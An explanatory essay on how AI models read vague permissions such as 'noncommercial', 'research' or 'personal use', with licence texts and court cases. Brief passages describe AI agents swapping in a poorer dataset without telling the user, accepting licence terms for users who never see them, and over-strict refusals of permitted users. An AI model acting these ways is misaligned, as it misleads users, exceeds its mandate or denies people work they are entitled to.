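# How AI models should interpret vague permissions such as noncommercial, research or personal use

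## What is a categorical permission, and where do AI models meet one?

A categorical permission is a rule that allows or forbids use by naming a kind of use rather than listing specific acts. Examples are "noncommercial use only", "for research purposes" and "personal use only". Photographers attach such rules to pictures, universities to datasets and software companies to free trials. Whoever issues the permission leaves the reader to work out which acts fall inside the category. That reader is now often a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask models whether a permission covers their use, send them to fetch the material, and rely on them to turn away users who fall outside the permitted category.

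A rule-giver can also list specific acts. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) studied AI licences that do this in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids people to use it to predict whether someone will commit a crime. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they counted 41,700 repositories under the main family of these licences in January 2024, about a quarter of all those with a licence attached. A reader can check a planned act against such a list line by line. But a list differs from a category only in degree, because its items are often small categories themselves. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found more than 45 separate prohibitions in Stability AI's, while AI21 Labs banned misinformation wholesale. A reader of that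 ban has to decide what counts as misinformation, much as they would have to decide what counts as commercial.

### Where the words turn up

AI companies put categories into the terms that their users accept. Anthropic, which makes Claude, restricts any limited-time trials of its services to "personal, non-commercial use only" in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), but the clause doesn't explain either adjective. An archived version of those terms for people in the United Kingdom prohibits using any part of the service for "any commercial or business purposes". It also counts people as consumers if they act "wholly or mainly" outside their trade or profession. Under that definition, a teacher who plans holidays with Claude all year and drafts one lesson with it is plausibly still a consumer, but has plausibly also used it once for a business purpose. In OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*,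 "personal, non-commercial use" is one of the things that the terms cover. The phrase describes a kind of customer and sets no limit, so a model that only searches for familiar words will misread some terms.

The second place AI models meet categorical permissions is in licences on data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes ready-made copyright licences, offers several with a NonCommercial clause (the NC term), and people attach these to everything from snapshots to datasets. Some AI companies write their own licences. In 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its M2.7 model free for "non-commercial purposes" and required prior written authorisation for commercial use. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether coding a commercial application with it required permission. Another user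 answered that personal use was fine and commercial use needed permission, which repeated the licence. A MiniMax employee then wrote that personal use was free with "no strings attached", and that for enterprise use it depended. Someone coding alone at home on an application they meant to sell could read all of this and still not know whether they needed permission. Another version of the licence (MiniMax, 2026) expressly permits "personal use, including self-hosted deployment for coding", and the development of applications, but it still doesn't settle whether this covers an application meant for sale.

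The third source is operators, the businesses or developers who build products on a model and instruct it, usually through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) explains that the company uses this text in its own chat apps to supply the current date and encourage certain habits. A system prompt can also grant permissions. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces the instructions for Anthropic's programming tool as they stood on 9 December 2025. The model is to help with "authorized security testing, defensive security, CTF challenges, and educational contexts", where CTF stands for capture-the-flag, a type of hacking contest. A university course in network security is clearly an educational context, but it is harder to tell whether the term covers a stranger who says she is teaching herself to write exploits.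 For tools that both attackers and defenders use, the prompt also requires "clear authorization context".

These rules address different parties. Klyman separates acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Anthropic's trial clause binds a person, and a model that reads it is not a party to that contract. The Claude Code prompt directs the model itself.

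### Four roles, and what a mistake costs

A model can read a category too loosely or too strictly. Who bears the harm, and whether anyone notices the mistake, depends on the model's task.

When an AI model acts as an adviser, it answers a question such as "may I use this dataset?" and the person decides. Advice that is too loose may lead that person to break a licence and find out only after building something on the material. The AI company will probably be little help, since Anthropic's terms warn users not to rely on any output without confirming it independently. Advice that is too strict prevents a use that the rule-giver would have happily allowed, and nobody hears about it. Doubt alone can also prevent a use. One commenter on the MiniMax page liked the model but was considering another because they were unsure whether the chance of earning a single cent would put their use outside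 the licence. A confident but mistaken "no" from an AI adviser would presumably deter more people than doubt does.

An agent downloads and uses the dataset itself. To get the weights of *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an image generator, a visitor to its page must click "Agree" to a non-commercial licence. An agent that clicks accepts those terms for a user who may never see the page. Anthropic makes users responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them, so the user still bears the consequences of a loose reading but no longer has a chance to refuse first. Those consequences also grow with time, because data is easy to leave out of a model before training and very hard to remove afterwards. An agent that reads the terms too strictly abandons the job or, worse, substitutes a poorer dataset without telling the user.

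A model acting as gatekeeper applies an operator's restriction to users. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority. Where instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but not what that instruction means. If the operator wrote "personal use only" and a user wants help with a speech for a colleague's retirement party, the model still has to decide whether the speech counts as personal use. A model that reads the restriction too loosely serves people the operator wanted to keep out, perhaps because the operator's own supplier required it, while one that reads it too strictly turns away people the operator wanted to serve. Klyman warned that closer enforcement of use policies could increase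 such false refusals. Since one line in a system prompt governs every conversation, a misreading is likely to recur across many of them.

A model acting as a judge makes a compliance judgment, which is a verdict on whether something a person or another model has already done falls within the rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how an Iowa school district applied a state law against library books that depict "sex acts" in 2023. The district had ChatGPT screen the entire catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. A wrongly strict verdict can deprive pupils of a book or, on an AI service, lead to a user losing their account. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services as they stood on 6 November 2025. Under all six, a violation could lead to suspension or termination, and none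 gave clear criteria for which violation would lead to which. Four of the six companies offered some human intervention in those decisions. The study does not show that models make the decisions, but all six services use automated filtering, so a case may well begin with a model's verdict.

Pandit and colleagues' work also suggests that the judge's task is hard for people. Two annotators read each service's terms using the same 59 questions and were told to record only factual statements. They still contradicted each other 29 times about what the documents contained, which should be easier to determine than whether a particular use complies.

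A judge's errors can also affect models trained later. Developers train models to refuse requests that violate their policies, and other models now do some of the grading that guides this training. A grader that takes "educational" to mean "enrolled at a school" will pass that reading on to the model it helps train, and users will never see the grader's verdict.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

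Some of these mistakes come from careless reading, but others involve questions that would be hard even for a careful lawyer, because the wording leaves the answer open in more than one way.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A word is vague when it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Learning more about what the speaker had in mind can resolve ambiguity but not vagueness, since the speaker may never have had a boundary in mind. The same word can be both ambiguous and vague, so even after we settle that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, it is still unclear how much distress is enough.

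"Noncommercial" is a word of this sort. Suppose an insurance company's staff choir photocopies song sheets that carry the NC term, for a free concert in a care home. On a user-based reading, the use is commercial because an insurance company is a commercial body. On a use-based reading, it is noncommercial because the sheets are used for a free concert. More detail about the concert can't settle which reading is right, because they are different meanings of the word. Rule-givers mix the two freely. The longer version of MiniMax's licence allows free use by non-profits, academic institutions and researchers (a test of the user) for noncommercial research or education (a test of the use). In the Hugging Face discussion, someone asked about a commercial *application*, and the company answered about personal and *enterprise* users.

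Even under the use-based reading, "noncommercial" is vague. Suppose a band puts an NC photograph on its posters. It plays for nothing at first, then for free drinks, then for petrol money, and eventually for fees that pay the rent. The posters are noncommercial at the start and commercial at the end, but nobody can point to the concert where they changed. A definition tends to move the vagueness to another word. MiniMax defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which helps with the first and last concerts but leaves people to argue about "primarily" for the ones in between.

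Rule-givers write in ordinary words and cannot foresee every case those words will have to cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture, and *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies his account to the rules that developers give AI models. Hart's example is a town rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly bans cars. It is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates and prams, which are vehicles of a sort, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, which is certainly a vehicle. Hart argued that a word has a settled core, where the reader should simply apply it, and a doubtful margin, or "penumbra", where the reader has to use discretion and consider the setting and the aims of the rule. If the council was worried about speed, for example, tricycles are probably allowed.

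The NC term has the same structure. A publisher that sells NC photographs as posters is in the core of commercial use, while a child who pins one above her bed is clearly outside it. In the margin are borderline cases, which competent readers of the rule could classify either way. Some arise from a technology or a chain of events that the rule-giver may not have considered. A commenter on the MiniMax page imagined a hobbyist who uses the model one weekend to repair a graphics driver and donates the repair to Linux, the free operating system, which Google and Amazon then run on their servers. The commenter concluded that the licence forbade this, but another reader could fairly answer that the hobbyist intended no commercial advantage.

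How much the core settles is open to dispute. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, asked about a military truck that someone wants to mount in the park as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, so it ought to be a core case, yet it seems odd to think the council meant to keep it out. If Fuller was right, a reader needs some idea of a rule's purpose even when the words look plain, and a model that only matches words to facts will sometimes be confidently wrong about cases it takes to be core.

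Courts gradually reduce the number of unclear cases, because each decision becomes a precedent that the next judge can compare a new case with. Courts never rule on most categorical permissions, though, and a model's answer in one conversation does not bind it in the next. Caputo notes that a model given only the general rule relies on its own understanding of the words.

### Six test cases

We need borderline cases to see how an interpretation of these permissions works. Six ordinary ones are useful.

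- A hobby blogger, who writes for pleasure, posts NC material on a page that carries advertisements.
- A university laboratory works with a noncommercial dataset on a project that a company funds.
- A company researcher uses a research-only dataset and publishes a paper, and the company ships no product from the work.
- A charity prints NC material and sells the copies at cost.
- A copy shop prints NC material for a school, and the school pays the shop for the printing.
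- A freelancer uses personal-use software to practise a skill for later paid work.

Each case separates facts that usually occur together. The charity takes money but makes no profit. The copy shop makes a profit, but the school that wanted the material does not. The researcher has a commercial employer but nothing to sell, and the laboratory is academic but its funding comes from outside academia. The blogger's income comes from advertisers rather than readers, and the freelancer's income has not come yet and may never come.

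A model can encounter any of the six in any of its roles. The owner of the copy shop might ask a chatbot before taking the order, or an agent might place the order for the school. The shop might send its request to a design service whose operator wrote "personal use only", or a model might grade a log containing the request months later.

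## What can "noncommercial" mean?

As the example of the insurance company's choir showed, "noncommercial" can describe either the user or the use. Even when it describes the use, people disagree about what makes a use commercial. It could be the activity the material serves, the money that changes hands, the main reason for the use, or the profit that may follow. With the user-based reading, that makes five tests, all of which appear in licences, statutes or proposals to reform them.

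### Five tests

The user test treats whatever a company does as commercial and whatever a school or charity does as noncommercial. It is easy to apply because a reader can usually find out what kind of organisation someone works for. American copyright law relies on it in places. Creative Commons' *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009) notes that the rules for internet radio treat a webcaster as noncommercial if it is tax-exempt or has applied in good faith to be. According to OER Africa's *What does non-commercial mean?*, many people in education also read licences this way and conclude that they may charge for course packs of NC material. Hofman, whom OER Africa cites, objected in 2009 that under this test a private school could not teach with the material, and a company could not use it even for charitable work.

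The activity test classifies a use by its purpose. Teaching, research and worship are noncommercial, while selling and advertising are commercial. American judges draw a similar distinction when they decide whether copying without permission was fair, considering whether it served nonprofit education or was commercial. Creative Commons' *4.0/NonCommercial* records proposals for a clearer NC term, which the organisation invited before it issued version 4.0 of its licences. One would have declared all teaching and learning noncommercial. Critics replied that "education" is even harder to define. A cookery class on a cruise ship, for instance, is teaching, but it is also part of what the passengers pay for.

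The payment test treats a use as commercial if money changes hands. Its appeal is that money is easier to observe than purpose. Another proposal in that debate would have limited commercial use to selling, bartering or hiring out the work, or putting it in a paid advertisement, on the grounds that every legal system already defines such transactions. Under that proposal, a company could put an NC photograph on its own website to look friendlier, and the use would be noncommercial because the company isn't selling anything. A broader version of the test counts any money connected with the use, but it has to exclude wages, or every lesson by a paid teacher would be commercial.

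Under the main-aim test, a use can bring in some money and still be noncommercial. It is commercial only if the chief reason for it is income or some other business advantage. A band that plays for fun is noncommercial even if it accepts petrol money, but it would be commercial if it played mainly for that money. Applying the test requires knowing why people act, which a receipt doesn't show.

Finally, under the later-profit test, a use is commercial if someone could foreseeably profit from it, now or later. This protects a licensor against a firm that does all its development under the free licence and starts to pay only at launch. The test is also very broad, because almost anything a person learns might earn money some day.

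### The NC term and the word "primarily"

The Creative Commons NC term depends on the main aim of a use. Version 3.0 barred users from exercising their rights in ways "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". Version 4.0 permits copying and sharing "for NonCommercial purposes only", and defines NonCommercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons dropped "private" because it considered the word irrelevant and potentially confusing, and it says the meaning has not changed. MiniMax's definition of commercial use has nearly the same wording, so most of what follows applies to its licence too.

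Both versions add one exception, which lets people swap the work for other copyrighted works, by file-sharing for example, as long as nobody pays. Creative Commons included it partly because an American court, ruling against the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, treated swapping songs as commercial even though no money changed hands. The exception does not cover other kinds of barter, such as a café owner trading lunches for an NC print.

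Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that no activity is completely cut off from commerce. The licence's definition therefore uses the word "primarily" to focus on the main purpose of the use, which allows a minor commercial purpose. During the debate over version 4.0, someone proposed removing "primarily". A hobby blogger who hoped her advertisements would cover the hosting bill would then have broken the licence, because any commercial aim would have been enough.

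But the word leaves unclear how to weigh one purpose against another. One way is to consider whether the blogger would have posted the picture without the advertisements. Another is to compare what the page earns with what it costs. If she writes for pleasure and the advertisements unexpectedly pay her rent, her use is noncommercial by the first method but probably not by the second. Creative Commons describes its definition as based on intent, which favours the first, but "directed towards" seems to allow a reader to infer her purpose from how she set up the page, whatever she says about her motives.

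Creative Commons rejects the user test. No class of user is automatically allowed or excluded, and a company may use NC material if the use itself qualifies, although Creative Commons concedes in a footnote that nonprofits can probably do more with it. It also rejects a simple activity test, since it warns licensors that some educational uses are commercial. Nor does it accept licensors' own definitions. If a photographer writes beside the licence that blogs with advertisements count as commercial, the note does not become part of the licence. Such a note shows what the photographer wants, which may well matter to the person an AI model is advising, but in Creative Commons' view it does not change what the licence forbids.

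Creative Commons left the definition flexible on purpose. It considers a complete list of permitted uses impossible, and adds that conflicts between licensors and users appear to be few. This might mean that people mostly agree, but it might also mean that people in doubt avoid using the material, as one commenter on the MiniMax page was thinking of doing.

### Licences that define the word otherwise

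NVIDIA released its Prismer model for noncommercial use only and defined "non-commercially" as "for research or evaluation purposes only". The lawyer Mitchell, in *NVIDIA Prismer License*, thought this might be the shortest definition of the term in any licence and called it surprisingly narrow, because it leaves out education, private entertainment and charity. A teacher who uses Prismer to prepare a lesson is doing neither research nor evaluation. A company that tests whether the model would suit a product is evaluating it, so its use seems to be allowed. An AI model that relies on the everyday meaning of "noncommercial" without reading the definition could wrongly allow the teacher's use and refuse the company's. The licence also lets NVIDIA and its affiliates use the work commercially, so permission depends partly on who the user is.

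PolyForm Project's *PolyForm Noncommercial 1.0.0*, a ready-made software licence that Mitchell helped to write, takes the opposite approach. It permits "any noncommercial purpose" but never defines "noncommercial". Mitchell explains that this was deliberate, so that the licence would not exclude uses that people intuitively regard as noncommercial. The licence then describes two groups of uses that are certainly allowed. Individuals may use the software for purposes such as study, hobbies and religious observance, but only "without any anticipated commercial application", which is a later-profit test. For organisations, the licence applies a user test, permitting use by charities, educational institutions and public research organisations, among others. Mitchell notes that this holds whatever obligations come with their funding.

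PolyForm's licence would therefore cover the company-funded laboratory among the six test cases, because a university runs it. The freelancer who practises for later paid work would not fit the clause on personal uses. They would have to argue that practice is a noncommercial purpose in the ordinary sense, and nothing in the licence supports that argument.

*PolyForm Noncommercial 2.0.0 pre.2* (Mitchell, 2025), a newer draft published in November 2025, changes both clauses. Its sentence on personal uses no longer contains the condition about commercial applications, and it states that its examples "do not rule out others". Version 1.0.0 covers use by a charity, but the draft covers "work on behalf of" one, which would seem to include a paid contractor.

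### Whose purpose, and at what moment?

The contractor is a problem for every test because the two parties involved have different purposes. In *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019) reviewed the licences of datasets that AI researchers often use and found several problems of this kind. Many of these licences prohibit commercial use, and the paper argued that nobody could work out what the prohibition meant.

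They first asked whose intention counts when an employee of a for-profit company takes part in basic research to learn how something works, but the employer wants an advantage over its competitors. The reverse can happen at a university, where researchers may have purely academic aims while the technology transfer office looks for results to patent. They also asked whether a company working for a non-profit on one project may train a model on the data for that client, whether it may reuse the model afterwards, and whether it matters if the company earns nothing from the project except good publicity. A use might also begin as noncommercial and become commercial later, and it is unclear who would decide that it had. They warned that the owner of a dataset may have a financial reason to reinterpret its terms.

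The criticism is fair where a licence leaves "commercial" undefined, but the NC term does better on some of these points. Because it depends on the main purpose of the use, the employer's status does not decide the first case, and publicity that is only a by-product should not matter in the third. If the company later reuses the model for paying clients, that looks like a new use with its own purpose, at least if the data licence extends to the model. The word "intended" suggests that the purpose at the time of the use counts, so a patent that nobody had in mind would not turn a finished experiment into a breach. But a university with a patent office always has patents somewhat in mind, and the NC term does not specify whether the laboratory's intention or the university's matters more. Benjamin and colleagues proposed replacing the single word with a set of separately named rights.

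American courts have considered whether a company may charge a non-profit user to photocopy material licensed for noncommercial use. The non-profit Great Minds publishes a mathematics curriculum, Eureka Math, which it sells as books and also releases free under a Creative Commons 4.0 licence with the noncommercial (NC) term. In late 2015 and early 2016, it discovered that FedEx shops in Michigan and New York were charging school districts to copy the material. It demanded that FedEx pay royalties or stop, and sued when FedEx refused. A district court dismissed the case, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018).

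FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and that it would have broken the licence if it had been the licensee. Great Minds did not claim that the schools had gone beyond noncommercial use. The judges therefore only had to decide whether a school with a right to make copies may pay somebody else to make them. The licence did not cover this, so they turned to the law of agency, under which one person can act on behalf of another. They held that a licensee may use outside help unless the licence clearly states otherwise.

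Great Minds argued that FedEx had become a licensee in its own right because the licence makes an offer to "every recipient" of the material. The judges answered that teachers receive the material too, so this reading would make a licensee of every teacher who copied a worksheet on the school's instructions. They refused to read the licence that way without a clear statement. They also found no basis in the text for treating a school that tells its staff to make copies on its own machine differently from one that gets the same copies from a shop.

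Great Minds also relied on older cases that copy shops had lost over materials for students. The judges found those cases irrelevant, partly because they concerned fair use, which FedEx had not pleaded. The judges added that FedEx sold a copying service, not ready-made copies.

Great Minds lost again a year later, in the Ninth Circuit's *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc.* (2019). It had stressed that Office Depot actively sought the schools' printing business, as Creative Commons' *Great Minds v Office Depot* recounts. Applying California law, the court still held that the schools were exercising their own rights through Office Depot, which did not become a licensee by doing their printing. The court declined to rehear the case in February 2020.

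Creative Commons' *U.S. Appellate Court Enforces CC's Interpretation of NonCommercial* welcomed the ruling, which matches the organisation's view that noncommercial users may hire commercial printers. But both courts decided whose use it was, and the parties agreed about the rest, so neither court had to interpret "noncommercial". The decisions leave open, for example, whether a for-profit school's lessons would qualify. Neither decision would give much support to a shop that printed Eureka Math books in advance and sold them to passing teachers. A licensor can also still write a licence that forbids outside printers.

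### The broadcaster in Cologne

In a German case, the parties disagreed about what "noncommercial" meant. A photographer had put a picture of a demonstration on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under version 2.0 of the NC licence, and the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio used it to illustrate an article on its website. The photographer asked for an injunction, €310 in damages and his legal costs. Deutschlandradio replied that it was performing a public duty, not running a business.

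In March 2014 the district court in Cologne sided with the photographer. It held that noncommercial use meant purely private use, which did not include use on a broadcaster's website. The court relied on a German copyright rule that an author who grants rights in unclear terms keeps any rights that the purpose of the contract does not require them to give away. It also considered the broadcaster's public status irrelevant, since a photographer who excludes commercial stations presumably means to exclude public ones as well. Raab (2014), in *Cologne District Court equates non-commercial use with private use under Creative Commons*, objected that the court had treated the term as undefined although paragraph 4(b) of the licence defines it. Weller (2014), in a talk on the case, wondered whether an organisation can act "purely privately" at all, and how the ruling would affect teachers who use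 NC material in class.

On appeal the judges rejected the private-use reading but struggled to replace it. OLG Köln's *Urteil vom 31.10.2014* (2014), the appeal judgment, begins by noting that people use the licence all over the world, so peculiarities of German law cannot decide its meaning. The licence's wording made clear that the particular use counts, not the user's line of work, so the broadcaster could not rely on being a non-profit body. Nor was its website strictly free, since people in Germany pay a broadcasting contribution for the programmes.

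The judges then looked at other evidence and found some on both sides. They treated a Creative Commons brochure as evidence of how people understand the licence, not as an authoritative interpretation. According to the brochure, the use matters, yet any picture on a private company's website is clearly commercial, even if visitors pay nothing. The judges also took from it that payments that only cover costs can still be compensation. Licensors' motives were no clearer, since some want to stop others profiting from free work and some want to help institutions that can't afford to pay. The judges did not think Deutschlandradio was one of those institutions. Creative Commons' own survey of internet users pointed to considerable uncertainty. The copyright rule that had decided the case in the lower court gave no clear answer either, and the judges doubted that it suited licences meant to spread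 work widely.

So they applied the rule that when standard contract terms remain unclear, the doubt counts against the party who imposed them. The photographer had not written the licence, but he had made it the condition for using his picture. The licence could be read as allowing a public institution to use the picture at least where it gained no direct financial advantage, so Deutschlandradio won on this point.

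Deutschlandradio still lost most of the case. It had cropped the photographer's name out of the picture, which broke the licence's separate rule on credit, and any breach of the licence ends the permission. The photographer won his injunction and €482.13 in legal costs. He got no damages, because he gave the picture away for noncommercial use and the judges therefore valued such use at zero.

Both Cologne courts found the licence unclear, but they reached opposite results because one resolved the doubt in favour of the author and the other resolved it against the person who had set the terms. The appeal judges found only that the licence could be read as treating public broadcasting as noncommercial. They did not decide what would count as an indirect advantage, or whether money saved on a stock photograph is one. They also allowed a further appeal because Germany's highest civil court had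 not yet ruled on such questions.

### The six cases under each test

The table applies the five tests to the six cases as if every permission read "noncommercial". The payment column counts money the user receives in connection with the use, excluding wages. The later-profit column counts foreseeable profit for anyone involved. The copy shop has two rows, one treating the shop as the user and one treating the school as the user and the shop as its agent.

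| Case | User | Activity | Payment | Main aim (NC term) | Later profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby blogger with advertisements | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Commercial | Noncommercial | Commercial |
| University laboratory, company funding | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Commercial | Unclear | Commercial |
| Company researcher, paper but no product | Commercial | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Unclear | Commercial |
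| Charity selling copies at cost | Noncommercial | Unclear | Commercial | Unclear | Noncommercial |
| Copy shop, as the user | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| School, with the shop as its agent | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Commercial |
| Freelancer practising for paid work | Unclear | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Unclear | Commercial |

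Every row except the shop's own contains both "commercial" and "noncommercial" verdicts. Under the payment test, the charity is commercial and the company researcher is noncommercial. The later-profit test reverses both verdicts. The choice of test hardly matters for the copy shop. Its verdict depends on whose use the reader takes it to be, which is the only question the two American courts decided.

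A small change to a test can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose the payment test counted only money paid for the material itself. The blogger and the laboratory would both become noncommercial, because the blogger's readers pay nothing and the laboratory's sponsor is not buying the dataset. The copy shop might too, on the Second Circuit's view that FedEx sold a service. Only the charity would remain commercial, although it makes no profit and many licensors would presumably be glad to help it.

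Under the NC term, the laboratory's case depends on what the company gets for its money. If the company donates without conditions, research is still the main aim, but that would be harder to believe if the company got exclusive rights to the results. The researcher's case similarly depends on why the employer wants the paper published.

More facts would help less with the charity, since we already know that it wants only to cover its costs. The Cologne judges' remark about cost-covering payments counts against it, as does a passage in the FedEx judgment that gives selling copies as an example of going beyond the licence. But neither court was considering a seller that makes no profit, and the charity can answer that its main purpose is to get the material to people and that it charges only as a means to that end.

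The freelancer is practising unpaid, but with the aim of earning money later. Read literally, "directed towards commercial advantage" covers that practice. The same reading would also bar most apprentices from using an NC textbook.

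## What can "research use" and "personal use" mean?

Many permissions mention research, either alone or together with noncommercial use, as NVIDIA's Prismer licence does. "Research" has at least four senses. Someone who says she works in research might mean that she has a job at a university, runs experiments, publishes what she learns, or works on things her employer doesn't sell yet.

### Institution, activity, aim and stage

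If "research" refers to a type of institution, the permission covers universities and research institutes. This is as easy to check as the user test for "noncommercial", but it would include a university's marketing department and exclude an amateur astronomer. If "research" refers to an activity, the permission covers anyone who investigates something methodically to learn something new. This includes the astronomer, but people can disagree about how methodical the work must be and how new the result must be.

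"Research" can also mean work that aims to add to public knowledge. A company's experiment would then count as research only if the company published it. Or the word can mean the work that comes before a product, which is roughly how the European Union's AI Act uses it. As Quintais explains in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* (2025), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system before someone puts the system on the market or into service. Supplying the system for free also counts as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

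In one of the six test cases, a company researcher uses a research-only dataset and publishes a paper, and no product follows. Her work is research in every sense except the institutional one. If her employer never lets her publish, her work no longer counts as research by its aim either. If another team builds a product on the dataset a year later, that team's work is not at the research stage, though hers was.

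The company-funded university laboratory passes the institutional test and presumably the activity test. Whether it aims at public knowledge depends on its contract, since some sponsors might want a right to block publication. The stage test gives an odd result if the laboratory studies a product that its sponsor already sells, because the work may be an ordinary academic study but does not come before a product.

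Evaluating a model before buying it is harder to classify. Suppose an insurance company runs a research-only model on a thousand old customer letters to decide whether to pay for the commercial version. The insurer is not a research institution, and the results go to a purchasing manager rather than to the public. But it has not deployed anything, so the trial counts as research in the stage sense. In the activity sense, the answer depends on whether learning that a product suits one buyer counts as new knowledge. NVIDIA's Prismer licence mentions "evaluation" separately from research, which suggests that its drafters did not rely on "research" to cover such trials. The insurer's case is weaker if a licence mentions only research, though a company selling a commercial version might welcome the trial.

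### The European exception for research organisations

European copyright law combines two of these senses in an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text or data to get information from it. Mining usually involves copying, which would otherwise need the copyright owner's consent. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums, make these copies "for the purposes of scientific research" if they have lawful access to the works. They may also keep the copies so that others can verify the results. The exception does not cover the amateur astronomer, who is not an organisation, or the university's marketing department, whose purpose is not scientific.

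Quintais breaks Article 2's definition of a research organisation into parts. The organisation can be a university, an institute, a hospital or another body, but its main goal must be scientific research, or teaching that also involves research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. No company with decisive influence over the organisation may get preferential access to its results.

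A research organisation can therefore partner with a business and still rely on the exception, and it may even use a private partner's tools for the mining. The laboratory in the test cases would lose its status only if the sponsor had both decisive influence and preferential access. A sponsor that sees the results a month early but has no control over the university does not seem to meet both conditions.

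The company researcher can't use Article 3, even if her paper is academic. She has to rely on Article 4, which lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

Research organisations can ignore such opt-outs. ALLEA's *Statement on TDM Exception* (2026), from the European federation of academies of sciences, states that contracts cannot override Article 3 either. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, the "lawful access" that Article 3 requires covers subscriptions and material that is freely available online, but a publisher cannot use its terms to rule out research mining. If an AI model advising a university library reads only the publisher's ban on automated access, it could therefore wrongly tell the library that it may not mine the collection.

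The directive does not define "research" for private licences, and a university professor who labels a dataset "research only" may well want company scientists to use it. The definition is unsettled even within European law. Quintais warns that member states may implement it differently and argues that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide what it means.

### Kneschke v. LAION

A German dispute may give that court the chance. LAION, a non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which people can use to train image generators. To build it in 2021, LAION downloaded the pictures and had software check whether each one matched its description. One picture was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued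 for an injunction, arguing among other things that LAION was not doing research and was too close to commercial AI companies.

In *Urteil vom 27.09.2024* (2024), the Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg) dismissed the claim. It defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, and held that this includes work that only prepares for later discoveries. Compiling a dataset may not produce new knowledge by itself, but scientists can learn from the dataset afterwards. LAION had released the dataset free of charge, which made it available to people who study neural networks, and the court considered that enough to show a research aim.

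Kneschke pointed out that companies used the dataset too. The judges thought this irrelevant because research by a commercial company is still research, although the German version of the exception does not cover it. They used the word "research" broadly, since they were referring to companies that train and improve their own AI systems and did not separate research from ordinary product development.

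They also held that LAION's purpose was noncommercial. This depended only on the nature of the activity, not on the organisation's structure or funding. LAION gave the dataset away, and nothing suggested that it was developing a commercial product of its own, so its members' paid jobs at AI companies made no difference.

Kneschke also tried to show that a company controlled LAION. Two LAION members, one of them a co-founder, worked for the same AI company, but the judges did not accept this as proof of decisive influence. Kneschke also submitted a 2021 chat in which the co-founder apparently offered early access to a company that had donated $5,000. He had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access. Nothing showed that the donor had decisive influence, so the judges did not decide whether such an offer would count as preferential access.

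The appeal court upheld the result on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), classes building the dataset as applied research because the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge. Commercial providers could also use the dataset, but this did not matter because no private company had decisive influence over LAION. According to a notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal court also reasoned that anyone who releases work openly makes it available to everyone, including companies. The appeal court's argument is easier to defend than the regional court's because it works even if the companies' use of the dataset is not research.

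LAION would have won the appeal even without the research exception, because the appeal judges held that the general exception in Article 4 also applied. The agency had written its ban in ordinary prose, and Kneschke had not shown that this was machine-readable in 2021. The regional court had leaned the other way, suggesting that prose is machine-readable once software can understand it, so the answer depends on the technology available at the time. If that view prevails, a sentence on a website that had no effect on a crawler in 2021 could be a valid opt-out against an AI agent today.

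The Federal Court heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge said the court must refer any open questions of European law to the Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that a referral was likely and would raise questions about research exemptions. The Federal Court is due to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

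Companies may come to need the label "research" less. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that on 3 November, in a case about Google's Gemini models, an adviser to the Court of Justice said Article 4 usually covers AI training. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

### How a research restriction travels

LAION made its dataset available to everyone. Other datasets are restricted to research use, which can affect models built on them and, in turn, the systems built on those models.

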